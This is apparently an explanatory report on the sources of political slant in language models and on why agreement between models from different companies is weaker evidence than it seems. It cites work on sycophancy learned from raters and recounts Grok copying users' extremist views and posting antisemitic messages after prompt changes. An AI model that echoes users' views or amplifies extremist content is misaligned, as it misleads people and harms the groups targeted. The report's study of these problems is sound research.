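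People who put accuracy first want the model to state what the evidence supports, whichever party benefits, and to stay neutral only on values. Such a model would disappoint many on the left about rent control and many on the right about human-caused climate change. If a test included more questions on which one party is wrong, an accurate model would appear to favor the other party. This approach works well when the evidence is strong but offers less guidance when experts disagree, and an answer can be selective even if every statement in it is true.

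Others treat the midpoint between left and right as neutral. Phan and colleagues' training method rewards answers that fall halfway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example. A midpoint is easy to measure and is designed to favor neither side, but it moves when a party changes its position, and a factual answer should not fall halfway between a true claim and a false one. The researchers acknowledge that the midpoint may not be what most people would agree on. They suggest that developers could instead aim for the views of a citizens' assembly, a randomly selected group that studies an issue before recommending a policy.

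Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's method implies a different standard, under which an answer is neutral if people from both parties see it as neutral. This lets readers decide, rather than companies and experts. However, readers can be wrong about facts, and a vague answer may satisfy everyone without being informative. The three researchers regard perceived slant as only one of several things to consider.

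Some political scientists avoid the word "bias" because it implies a deviation from a neutral point that nobody has defined. They prefer to measure which positions a model takes. On this view, a model with a known lean may be acceptable if users can choose among others. In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall suggests that having competing models with different, well-informed views could be healthy, but could also give a few billionaires control over political information. For now, he argues, technology executives largely decide which way their models lean.

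Governments can also try to set the standard. President Trump's executive order on "woke AI" requires chatbots supplied to the US government to be free of political bias. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) notes that the order's definition of bias favors the government's position on contested subjects such as diversity programs. A chatbot that met this definition under one administration might fail it under the next without changing its answers.

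## Which training choices produce political slant?

Researchers can't tell from a chatbot's answers alone which stage of training made them lean politically, so they change one stage and keep the rest fixed, or compare copies of a model from before and after a stage. Companies rarely release the copies of their largest models needed for this work, so most of the evidence comes from small models that anyone can download. This evidence suggests that models pick up political associations in pretraining, and that post-training strongly affects which of them appear in answers.

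### Pretraining data

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) ran an influential early experiment, reported in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They continued the pretraining of two existing models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on partisan text. They built left-leaning, right-leaning and center collections of both news articles and Reddit posts, making six collections of similar size. Each model started from its original version in every run, so only the added text differed.

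The researchers then scored the models with the Political Compass, whose social scale runs from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative). The models generally shifted toward the political lean of the text they were trained on. Most shifts were small, but left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. The experiment showed that partisan text can change a model's lean, but both models are long obsolete, and developers don't normally train on text from only one side.

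*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) measured the political slant of text used to train three open models. The study sampled documents and had other language models classify each one as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Excluding code and mathematics, about 5.4% of pretraining documents leaned left or right, and there were between 1.7 and 2.6 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. One of the three models, OLMo 3, also has public post-training data. Less of it was political, but the imbalance was larger, at about 6.3 to one in the example answers and 4.5 to one in the preference data. The true ratios may be higher, because the classifier missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones in validation tests.

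The researchers also compared the text with the models' positions on eight policy issues, using 239 statements from European voting-advice tools. The average correlation was 0.88. OLMo 3's base model already leaned the same way as its later versions, for instance in favor of environmental protection and against restrictive migration policy. Post-training strengthened these positions but did not reverse them.

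This correlation does not prove that the text caused the lean, because Ceron and colleagues did not alter the text and retrain a model. The pretraining collections also had very similar positions (an average correlation of 0.96), so a model's positions would probably match a collection it had never seen almost as well as the one it was trained on.

Social stereotypes also seem to begin in pretraining. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 780 model copies saved at different points in training. In one OLMo 2 model, most of the stereotyping appeared within the first 7% of pretraining, and later stages hardly changed it. Political positions may develop differently. A model can learn to link a nationality with laziness simply because the words often occur together, but a view on migration policy is more complex.

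### Example answers and ratings

Post-training usually begins with example answers, and the choice of examples can quickly change a model's positions. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained the same Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models on either of two popular collections. WildChat contains real conversations with an older ChatGPT model, and Alpaca contains tasks and answers written by software. The researchers then asked the models 550 questions on contested subjects, such as whether to stop immigration, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

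Developers use collections of examples such as WildChat and Alpaca to teach models to follow instructions. Training a small Llama model on WildChat raised its share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, and almost all of the change came in the first tenth of the training. Training on Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 1 point and the supportive share by 15. The difference reflects the examples in each collection. Among those on related subjects, 72% of the WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. A developer teaching a model to follow instructions could therefore change its politics without meaning to.

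Training on ratings usually changed the models' positions less. In the two sets of ratings that Bhatia and colleagues used, the preferred and rejected answers differed mostly in length, tone and style, and seldom in political position. The researchers call the resulting changes minimal, but on climate change, two of the three training methods raised the share of supportive answers by 20 and 27 points.

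The researchers also created pairs of answers that took opposite positions and marked the supportive answer as the better one. Training directly on these pairs, without a reward model, raised support on immigration by 53 points. A method that uses a reward model and penalizes the assistant for moving far from its starting point had almost no effect. Ratings can therefore produce slant, but only if the rated answers differ politically and the training method allows a large change.

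A nonpolitical experiment also suggests that the effect of training on ratings depends on what is rated. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) traces a preference for harmless options through the training of OLMo 3.1. The preference was no stronger after training on example answers than in the base model, but it rose sharply when the developers trained the model on ranked chat answers. A related model went through the same stages, but with answer pairs ranked by quality of reasoning, and did not develop the preference.

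Post-training can also make a model more neutral. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave 84 unfinished sentences to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", and wrote that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege". The post-trained model described Medicare for All neutrally and listed arguments on both sides of the abortion debate. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) reports a similar change in three other pairs of models. In Google's Gemma, for example, neutral responses rose from 3% to 22%.

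Tam also examined the model's internal activity. She had previously used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a pattern in the post-trained model that separates Democratic from Republican text. Post-training reduced the range of scores on this pattern by more than three-quarters, but the pattern remained, and amplifying it could still make the model write partisan text, so the model's neutral answers don't mean it has lost its partisan associations. The base model's scores can't be read as left or right, because the pattern came from the post-trained model.

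### Base and chat models from seven companies

The strongest claim that post-training creates slant is about countries rather than political parties. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared seven base models with the chat models that the same companies made from them. The models read short accounts of disputes between two countries. In one, a military aircraft from country A enters country B's airspace, and B shoots it down. A blames a navigation error, and B says the incursion was deliberate. The model must then choose which country acted more justifiably.

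The researchers filled in the names of eight countries, which make 28 pairs, and ran the test in English, French and Chinese. They swapped the countries' roles and the order of their names. They also asked which country had acted less justifiably, since a model that really favors a country should reverse its answer. The main results come from the 31 of 79 scenarios in which the models usually reversed their answers.

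The results are in log-odds. If a model gives China a probability of p and the other country a probability of q, then

log-odds = ln(p/q)

A value of 0 means that the model favors neither country, and a negative value means that it favors the other one. Qwen 2.5's base model scored −0.15, which corresponds to a 46% probability of choosing China and is statistically indistinguishable from neutral. The chat model scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1, which is a 95% probability. The four Chinese pairs scored as follows in English:

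| Model | Company | Base model | Chat model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 | Zhipu | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 | Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

The three Western models, from Meta, Google and the French company Mistral, all moved against China, by between 0.72 and 2.04. Six of the seven companies' models moved toward their maker's side, which for the Western models means only that they became less favorable to China. Only Qwen ended up clearly favoring China. Mistral's chat model disfavored France in English and favored it only when the researchers used French.

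The shift of six of the seven models toward their makers' side could also be a coincidence. If each model were equally likely to move either way, at least six would move toward their makers' side, or at least six away from it, 12.5% of the time (p = 0.125). A test that also uses the size of each shift gives p = 0.032, but more than a third of the total shift comes from Qwen.

Two of the seven comparisons are doubtful. Mistral's base model gave almost no probability to either permitted answer. GLM's base model behaved unlike the others, and the researchers suspect that it had already received some instruction training. Four of the other five comparisons showed a shift in the expected direction.

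The test also forces a choice, which can exaggerate a lean. When the chat models could explain their reasoning in a sentence or two before choosing, Qwen's score fell from +2.91 to +0.84. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that the base models may have preferences that their test missed. All the models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), so the results may not hold for the largest chatbots. The researchers could not tell which part of post-training changed Qwen, or whether Alibaba intended the change.

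### What reward models inherit

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They tested ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma, on questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models tended to give higher scores to words about individual freedom and achievement, and the Gemma-based ones to words about love and relationships.

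To test whether the underlying model caused this difference, the researchers trained new reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same ratings and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start. It narrowed during training on about 77,000 comparisons, but stopped closing about a third of the way through. In other runs, the gap largely disappeared after roughly 100,000 comparisons, but reward models built on Qwen still differed from the other two at that point.

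The new reward models started from versions of Llama and Gemma that had already been post-trained, so this experiment alone can't show that the difference began in pretraining. The base models provide better evidence of that, because their word probabilities showed the same contrast between freedom and love.

The two studies measured different things, so their findings are compatible. Bladon and Bent found that a preference between countries was hard to detect in most base models and appeared after post-training. Christian and colleagues found that differences between base models can persist after training on identical ratings. Since developers use reward models in post-training, a tendency from pretraining could pass into the reward model and then into the chatbot. Neither study measured left-right slant, so they can't show whether pretraining or post-training affects it more.

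*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) measured left-right slant in reward models using 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, with each pair on the same topic. Three public reward models trained on human preferences all gave higher average scores to the left-leaning statements. The researchers then trained new reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones. They combined three sizes of base model with four sets of facts, and the resulting reward models leaned left in 11 of the 12 combinations. Larger models usually leaned further left.

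The facts contained very little political content, and Fulay and colleagues removed what they found before training, so it probably did not cause the lean. They also considered writing style, since a reward model might mark down both false and right-leaning statements if, for example, both contained "not" more often. But a simple program based on short runs of words alone showed a similar lean on only one of the four sets of facts. Style therefore explains little of the lean, and the researchers did not identify its cause.

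The reward models' left lean may have come from pretraining. That would fit what Christian and colleagues found, but nobody has shown it for these models. The lean does not show that left-wing positions are truer, because the test statements were partisan claims with no known answer. On taxes, the reward models scored the right-leaning side higher.

A reward model that prefers left-leaning statements need not resemble left-wing voters. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven reward models with the survey answers of 60 groups of Americans. The models came closest to people in the South with less formal education, and the ranking of groups by similarity was largely the same across models. This finding may partly reflect the method, which compares whole distributions of answers, so a reward model with only weak preferences will look most like a group whose opinions are evenly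 divided. Prompting the models to adopt a particular group's views did not remove their biases.

### How ratings pass into the trained model

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) tested whether bias among raters reaches the finished model. They changed some ratings of job recommendations to favor gender stereotypes, trained ordinary reward models on the ratings, and used those models to select a language model's training answers. The more biased the ratings, the more often the trained model recommended stereotypical jobs. It also gave more stereotypical film recommendations, although the altered ratings did not concern films. The experiment did not involve politics, but a political preference among raters could spread in the same way.

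Raters can create slant even if they favor neither party. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) mathematically analyzes the effect of raters preferring answers that agree with the view in the user's request. The reward model can then learn to score agreement highly, even if the requests come from both sides. A chatbot trained with that reward model would lean left for some users and right for others.

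Gaebler and colleagues also tested directly whether rewards can change a model's politics. They turned Anthropic's constitution, a public document on how its Claude models should behave, into 329 behaviors that software can score separately. They then raised the reward for conservative arguments and lowered the reward for liberal ones by the same amount, keeping the questions, candidate answers and training procedure the same.

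As the researchers increased the difference in rewards, all three models they trained moved to the right, including on topics that were not in the training data. Varying this difference moved the models across a political range about as wide as that among existing models. This is stronger evidence of cause than a comparison of finished chatbots, because only the reward changed. Raising the reward for helpfulness also made some models more liberal, so a developer can shift a model's politics while trying to improve something else.

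### System prompts

A developer can also change a chatbot's political answers without training, by editing the system prompt. In May 2025, Grok began to mention a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on X. Its developer, xAI, said that someone had changed the prompt without authorization. The company also began to publish Grok's prompts.

In early July 2025 xAI added an instruction that Grok should not avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler, and xAI removed the instruction. The company later said that other instructions, active for 16 hours, had led Grok to copy the tone and views of users' posts, including extremist ones, and that the underlying model was not the cause. Outsiders could see the published prompts but could not check the rest of this account.

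Prompts that ask for neutrality have a smaller effect. When Bladon and Bent told Qwen's chat model to answer as neutrally as possible, its lean toward China on the question of who acted more justifiably fell from +3.09 to +1.37. Phan and colleagues tested the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic publishes for Claude. The instructions made the model treat opposing subjects more consistently, but reduced its helpfulness by about as much.

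### Government rules

Chinese law requires developers to control political content. Under measures in force since August 2023, public generative AI services must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites people to subvert the state or undermines national unity. A 2024 technical document sets out how developers should apply these rules. They should not use a source of training text if more than 5% of it is illegal or harmful under Chinese rules. They also have to keep one list of questions the model should refuse and a second list of questions it should answer, including some about China's political system and history. In tests, the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample from the first list and no more than 5% of a sample from the second.

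These rules affect both training data and finished answers, but they do not explain all of Bladon and Bent's results. All four Chinese companies work under the same rules, yet only Alibaba's model clearly favored China. The researchers left out subjects such as Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang, where the rules probably matter most.

In July 2025, US President Trump signed an order on "woke AI" that requires language models to be truthful and neutral. It applies only to models that federal agencies buy. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to include these requirements in their contracts for language models and to update their purchasing procedures by March 2026.

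The order does not set a test for slant that a model must pass. Its ban on intentional partisanship wouldn't cover slant that came from ordinary training text or example answers, though its broader demand for neutrality might.

### Consistency training

A developer can also train a model to treat both sides alike. Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, this way on about 1,000 prompts. For half of the prompts, another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote left-leaning and right-leaning examples and judged how close Qwen's answer came to the midpoint between them. Answers at the midpoint earned the highest reward. On the other half, Qwen earned rewards for helping directly and thoroughly with political requests.

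The researchers combined balance and helpfulness because either is easy to achieve alone. A model can sound balanced by hedging or refusing, and it can be helpful by writing whatever one-sided text the user wants. In the prompts that rewarded balance, they multiplied the balance score by a helpfulness score, so a balanced answer that said little received a low score.

A different model, GPT-5.5, graded the results:

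| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment consistency | 20.9% | 61.5% |
| Helpfulness consistency | 51.6% | 95.1% |
| Even-handedness (Anthropic's test) | 82% | 98% |

On all three measures, the trained model scored higher than every larger commercial model tested. The result on Anthropic's test is especially useful because its prompts differ substantially from those used in training. Phan and colleagues report that the model remained as helpful as before.

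The method has other drawbacks. If the AI model that writes the left-leaning and right-leaning examples makes one side more extreme, the midpoint shifts, and the trained model will treat the new midpoint as balanced. The training also moved the model's own policy preferences toward the center, which some developers may not want. A model that fully helps both sides will also write strong one-sided arguments for anyone who asks.

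The researchers trained only one model, with topics drawn mainly from American and other Western politics. They tested single answers, not long conversations in which a user's views might gradually emerge. Sentiment consistency was 61.5% after training, so the grader still found many differences in how the model wrote about the two sides.

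## How much should agreement between models raise confidence?

A user can check a model's answer by putting the same question to a second model. If both give the same answer, that answer is usually more likely to be right than one model's answer alone. The increase depends on how often each model is wrong and how often both are wrong about the same question.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern version, in which a group decides by majority vote between two alternatives, one of them correct. All the voters must have the same chance of being right, above one half, and their errors must be independent, so that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. Under these conditions, the majority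 becomes more reliable as an odd-numbered group grows, and its chance of being right approaches 100%.

| Accuracy of each voter | Majority of three | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35.2% | 26.7% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 73.3% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.9% |

With three voters who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is wrong only if at least two are wrong, which happens on 2.8% of questions. With nine, at least five have to be wrong, which happens less than once in a thousand questions. In the 40% row, the voters are worse than chance, and voting makes the group less accurate than its members.

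Asking models in separate conversations does not guarantee that they meet the independence condition. Voters who never interact can still make the same mistake if the same thing misled them, such as a lying witness or, in the case of the Glasgow fire, perhaps a false caption.

Errors can also coincide just because some questions are harder than others. Suppose that 20% of questions are hard, and that two models each get half of the hard ones wrong, independently, and all the others right. Each model is then wrong on 10% of all questions. If their errors were independent across the whole set, both would be wrong on 1% of questions, but here both are wrong on a quarter of the hard ones, which is 5% of the total.

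The encyclopedia describes a fundamental tension between the theorem's independence and competence conditions, because they seldom hold together. If the theorem is applied to a single question, everything that might mislead all the voters is fixed, and their remaining mistakes may well be independent. But on a question where the usual sources are wrong, each voter may be right only 30% of the time. A majority vote among three would then be right 22% of the time, and among nine only 10%.

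*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) notes that one model's repeated answers to the same question are independent in this sense, as long as the prompt and settings stay the same. Collecting more answers shows which one the model favors. If the model usually gets the question wrong, a larger sample makes a wrong majority more likely.

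### When two models agree

If two models each answer 10% of yes/no questions wrongly and their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of questions, both are wrong on 1%, and they disagree on the remaining 18%. They agree on 82% of questions, and their shared answer is wrong on 1 in 82 of those, or about 1.2%.

The same calculation can be done in odds. The odds that one model's answer is right are 9 to 1. Each additional independent model that agrees multiplies the odds by 9, giving 81 to 1 for two models and 729 to 1 for three. Each model that disagrees divides the odds by 9, so a two-to-one majority is right 90% of the time, the same as a single model.

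Some disagreement is normal even among good models. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that if 20 independent models are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two models disagree with the majority about 61% of the time. In this ideal case, the strength of the evidence depends only on the margin, so a vote of 11 to 9 is as strong as two models agreeing with none against.

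To allow for correlated errors, let E1 be 1 when the first model is wrong and 0 when it is right, and define E2 in the same way for the second model. Let p1 and p2 be their error rates. The product E1 × E2 is 1 only when both models are wrong, so the covariance of E1 and E2 is the chance of that minus p1p2. The standard deviation of E1 is √(p1(1 − p1)), and that of E2 has the same form. The error correlation r is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, which gives

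chance that both are wrong = p1p2 + r√(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) derives this formula for two models that judge whether claims are true. The term p1p2 is how often both models would be wrong if their errors were independent, and the rest is the additional overlap from correlation. On a yes/no question, two wrong answers must be the same, so the formula also gives how often the models agree on a wrong answer.

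When both error rates are 10%, the square root is 0.09. A correlation of 0.4, close to some measured values for models from different companies, adds 0.4 × 0.09, or 3.6 percentage points, to the 1% expected if the errors were independent. Both models are then wrong on 4.6% of questions. Each is wrong on 10% overall, so each is wrong alone on 5.4%, and they disagree on 10.8%.

| | Independent errors | r = 0.4 |
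|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 84.6% |
| Models disagree | 18% | 10.8% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 4.6% |
| Wrong share of agreed answers | 1.2% | 5.2% |

A user who is 90% confident in one model's answer should therefore raise that to 94.8%, not 98.8%, when the second model agrees. The agreement multiplies the user's starting odds of 9 to 1 by about 2 instead of 9.

The correlated models also disagree less often, but each makes as many errors as before, so agreement hides more of them. A user could easily mistake the lower disagreement for a sign of quality. On yes/no questions, the share that both models get wrong is the sum of their error rates minus their disagreement rate, all divided by two, which here is (10 + 10 − 10.8)/2, or 4.6%. Someone who knows the error rates can therefore estimate false agreement without grading every answer. The error rates must apply to the questions at hand,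 though, because models also disagree less on easy questions.

Disagreement shows that one of the two models is wrong, but not which one. A user who settles every disagreement by picking a model at random will still be wrong on 10% of questions. To do better, the user needs some way to decide which model is right, such as a reliable source. If the errors are independent, looking up the 18% of questions on which the models disagree cuts the user's error rate from 10% to 1%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.4, the models disagree on 10.8% of questions, and looking those up cuts the error rate only to 4.6%. Comparing the answers exposes 90% of each model's errors in the independent case and 54% in the correlated one.

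Accuracy also limits false agreement, since two models cannot both be wrong more often than the better one is wrong. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of models with error rates of 10% and 5%. Both are wrong on 0.5% of questions if their errors are independent, and on 5%, the maximum, if the weaker model misses every question the better one misses.

A less similar second model is not always a better check, because it may also be less accurate. Suppose the user replaces one of the models that are wrong 10% of the time with one that is wrong 20% of the time, and the correlation falls from 0.4 to 0.2. The chance that both are wrong stays almost the same, at 4.4%. The models now agree on only 78.8% of questions, so 5.6% of their agreed answers are wrong, slightly more than before. The user also has to look up about twice as many disagreements.

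### Questions with many possible answers

Two models that are both wrong about a date or a name can give different wrong answers, so the user sees a disagreement. Suppose the two models with a correlation of 0.4 are again both wrong on 4.6% of open questions, but their wrong answers match only half the time. They then give the same wrong answer on 2.3% of questions. They agree on 86.9% of questions overall, and about 2.6% of those agreed answers are wrong, half the earlier share.

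On these open questions, disagreement becomes more common, at 13.1%, and harder to resolve. When two models disagree on a yes/no question, one of them must be right, but here both are wrong in about 18% of the disagreements, so the correct answer may not be among those given.

Agreement is even stronger evidence if wrong answers are spread evenly over many possibilities. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, use this assumption to combine models' answers, giving each vote more weight when there are more alternatives. With four options, two independent models that each err 10% of the time would agree on a wrong answer once in 300 questions, and only 0.4% of their agreed answers would be wrong.

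In practice, models choose some wrong answers much more often than others. On a multiple-choice test described in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If that figure applied to the two correlated models, about 4.5% of the answers they agreed on would be wrong, so having four options instead of two would help little.

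Open questions may also be harder. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave models the same science questions with and without answer options, and found that all the models got the same question wrong more often without the options. Switching to open questions could therefore raise the 4.6% and cancel some of the benefit of mismatched errors.

### What a larger group is worth

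Correlation also limits what a user gains by adding more models. Suppose k models all have error rate p, and every pair has error correlation r. The share of models that are wrong varies from question to question. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of this share, a measure of how widely it varies:

variance = p(1 − p)(1 + (k − 1)r)/k

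For n independent models, r is zero and the variance is p(1 − p)/n. Setting the two variances equal and solving for n gives the number of independent models that would carry as much information as the correlated group:

effective number of votes = k/(1 + (k − 1)r)

With a correlation of 0.39, three models are worth 3/1.78, or 1.7 independent votes, and nine are worth 9/4.12, or 2.2. The first few models provide most of the benefit, since five are already worth about 2. As k grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, about 2.6 here, so no number of models with this correlation would be worth three independent ones.

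*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports the correlation of 0.39, which is the average for nine models from seven developers. The formula assumes that all pairs of models are equally correlated, but the correlations in this group ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. Kohli repeated the calculation with a method that does not need this assumption and got 2.16 votes, compared with 2.18 from the formula, so the assumption made little difference for this group.

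If the models' errors remain positively correlated, adding more models does not reduce the variance to zero. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, prove for one common statistical model of correlated errors that even a majority vote among infinitely many agents would sometimes be wrong.

### The co-failure ceiling

The co-failure rate is the share of questions that every model in a group gets wrong. It limits any method that picks one of the models' answers, whether by majority vote, by giving more weight to the better models or by letting the user choose. Chen's proof is short:

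- On a question that every model gets wrong, all the available answers are wrong, so the method must pick a wrong one.
- Its accuracy therefore cannot exceed 1 minus the co-failure rate.

For the two models with a correlation of 0.4, the co-failure rate on yes/no questions is 4.6%, so the ceiling is 95.4%. To reach it, a method would have to pick the right model in every disagreement. To exceed it, the method would need an answer that neither model gave, for example from a document. If each model answers several times, the ceiling depends on how often all of those answers are wrong, since the method could pick any of them.

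With two models, the co-failure rate follows from their error rates and correlation. Chen proves that this is no longer true with three or more. Suppose three models are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 yes/no questions, and every pair has a correlation of 0.4, so any two of them are both wrong on 46 questions. Two very different groups fit this description:

| Models that are wrong | Questions in group A | Questions in group B |
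|---|---|---|
| None | 838 | 792 |
| Exactly one | 24 | 162 |
| Exactly two | 138 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 46 |

In group A, exactly two models are wrong on 138 questions, 46 for each of the three possible pairs. In group B, whenever two models are wrong, the third is too. The groups have the same error rates and pairwise correlations, but the co-failure rate is 0 in group A and 4.6% in group B.

The accuracy of a majority vote also differs between the groups, as Zhang (2026) points out for three correlated voters in general in *Unanimously Bullish*. The majority is wrong on 46 questions in group B and 138 in group A, where any one of the models alone would do better. Group A has the higher ceiling, but a majority vote falls well short of it because the other two models often outvote the only one that is right.

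All three models agree on 838 questions in each group, so a user who only counts agreements cannot tell the groups apart. But all of the unanimous answers in group A are right, while 46 of the 838 in group B (5.5%) are wrong. In group B, a third model's agreement gives the user no more reason to trust an answer that two models already share.

A unanimous answer from a large group can deserve less trust than one from a small group. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, show that this can happen when there is a small chance that something has made all the evidence wrong at once. Suppose that every model gives the same wrong answer to 1% of yes/no questions, and that on the rest each model is wrong 10% of the time, independently. When three models agree, they are right 98.5% of the time, but when 20 agree, they are right only 92.3% of the time. Twenty such models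 seldom all answer an ordinary question correctly, so a larger share of their unanimous answers comes from the questions that mislead every model. This happens even though the errors of any two models are only weakly correlated (0.08).

Measuring a group's co-failure rate requires giving all its models the same questions, grading the answers and counting the questions that every model got wrong. A small test can easily miss rare shared errors. Even if no shared errors appear in 100 questions, the true co-failure rate could still be about 3%.

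## Do models from different companies make the same mistakes?

Models from different companies share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on HELM, a public leaderboard from Stanford. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the match rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Almost every pair of models matched more often than chance.

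These percentages cover only the questions that both models missed. If the earlier pair, with error rates of 10% and a correlation of 0.4, matched on 60% of those questions, the two models would give the same wrong answer to about 2.8% of all questions.

Kim and colleagues also looked for traits that predict how often two models choose the same wrong answer on questions they both miss. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer raised this rate by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6. Accurate models matched more often than weak ones, even after the researchers allowed for these traits. One pair on HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

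The overlap also appears in résumé screening. When 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, their ratings differed from human ratings in strongly correlated ways. In a simulation, 20 employers used various models to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had decided independently, the figure would have been 0.75 to the power of 20, or 0.3%. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, so the shared rejections were not necessarily all mistakes.

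### Whether better models share more errors

Two strong models agree often simply because both are usually right. To remove this effect, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared the agreement they observed with the agreement they would expect from independent models of the same accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

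A score of 0 means two models agree no more often than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. The pair in the example above agrees on 89.2% of yes/no questions, and independent models would agree on 82%. Their similarity is therefore 7.2/18, or 0.4, the same as their error correlation. The full version of the score also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

Researchers sorted 130 open models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both tests and within individual subjects. All of these models date from early 2025 or earlier, and those in the study by Kim and colleagues are about as old.

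Experiments with newer models confirm that errors overlap across companies. They provide less evidence that the overlap is still growing, because most tested a single group of models at one time. Kohli comes closest to testing for growth. Keeping only the most accurate model from each of seven developers reduced the group's effective number of votes to 1.93. Seven models with the full group's average correlation would have had 2.09 effective votes, so the better models' errors were somewhat more alike.

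### When nine models agree

Kohli published these results in May 2026, using models from 2024 and 2025 that ranged from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The full group's 2.2 effective votes come from the study's main task, in which models read two sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Such questions can be ambiguous. For example, some people will think that "a man is playing guitar on a stage" implies that he is a musician, and others will not.

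The 1,000 sentence pairs came from a collection in which 100 people judged each pair, and the majority's judgment was the correct answer. All nine models were right on 290 pairs, and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one pair. The models all gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and they were right on 90.9% of those. Kohli calculates that nine independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed.

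All nine models gave the same wrong answer on 29 pairs. They also all missed another 22 pairs, but split between the two wrong answers, so a user comparing them would have seen a disagreement. Unanimous answers were still more reliable, since the majority was right on only 63.1% of the pairs where the models disagreed.

A model counted as wrong here if it disagreed with most people, even when they split 55 to 45. The 90.9% therefore may not apply to questions with a clear factual answer. But ambiguity does not explain most of the overlap. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 votes. On RewardBench, where a model picks the better of two responses and the correct choice is fixed, they were worth 1.99.

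Rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the labels hardly changed the result. Asking the models to reason step by step raised their average error correlation from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the accuracy of their majority vote from 72.0% to 69.2%. Kohli estimates that ten human judgments were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the three sets of sentences tested. The estimate is based on random draws from the pooled human answers, so it leaves out any correlation between particular people.

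The group's majority vote also did little better than the best single model on the main task, scoring 72.0% against 71.8%. On another set of sentences, it scored 77.7%, below the best model's 84.2%. A different model was best on each set, so a user would have to know beforehand which one to use.

### Questions that every model misses

In June 2026 Chen measured the co-failure rate for much larger groups of newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as well as small open models. The main group had 67 models from 21 providers. Chen left out models designed only for extended reasoning.

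| Test | Models | Questions | Missed by every model | Co-failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 67 | 330 | 17 | 5.2% |
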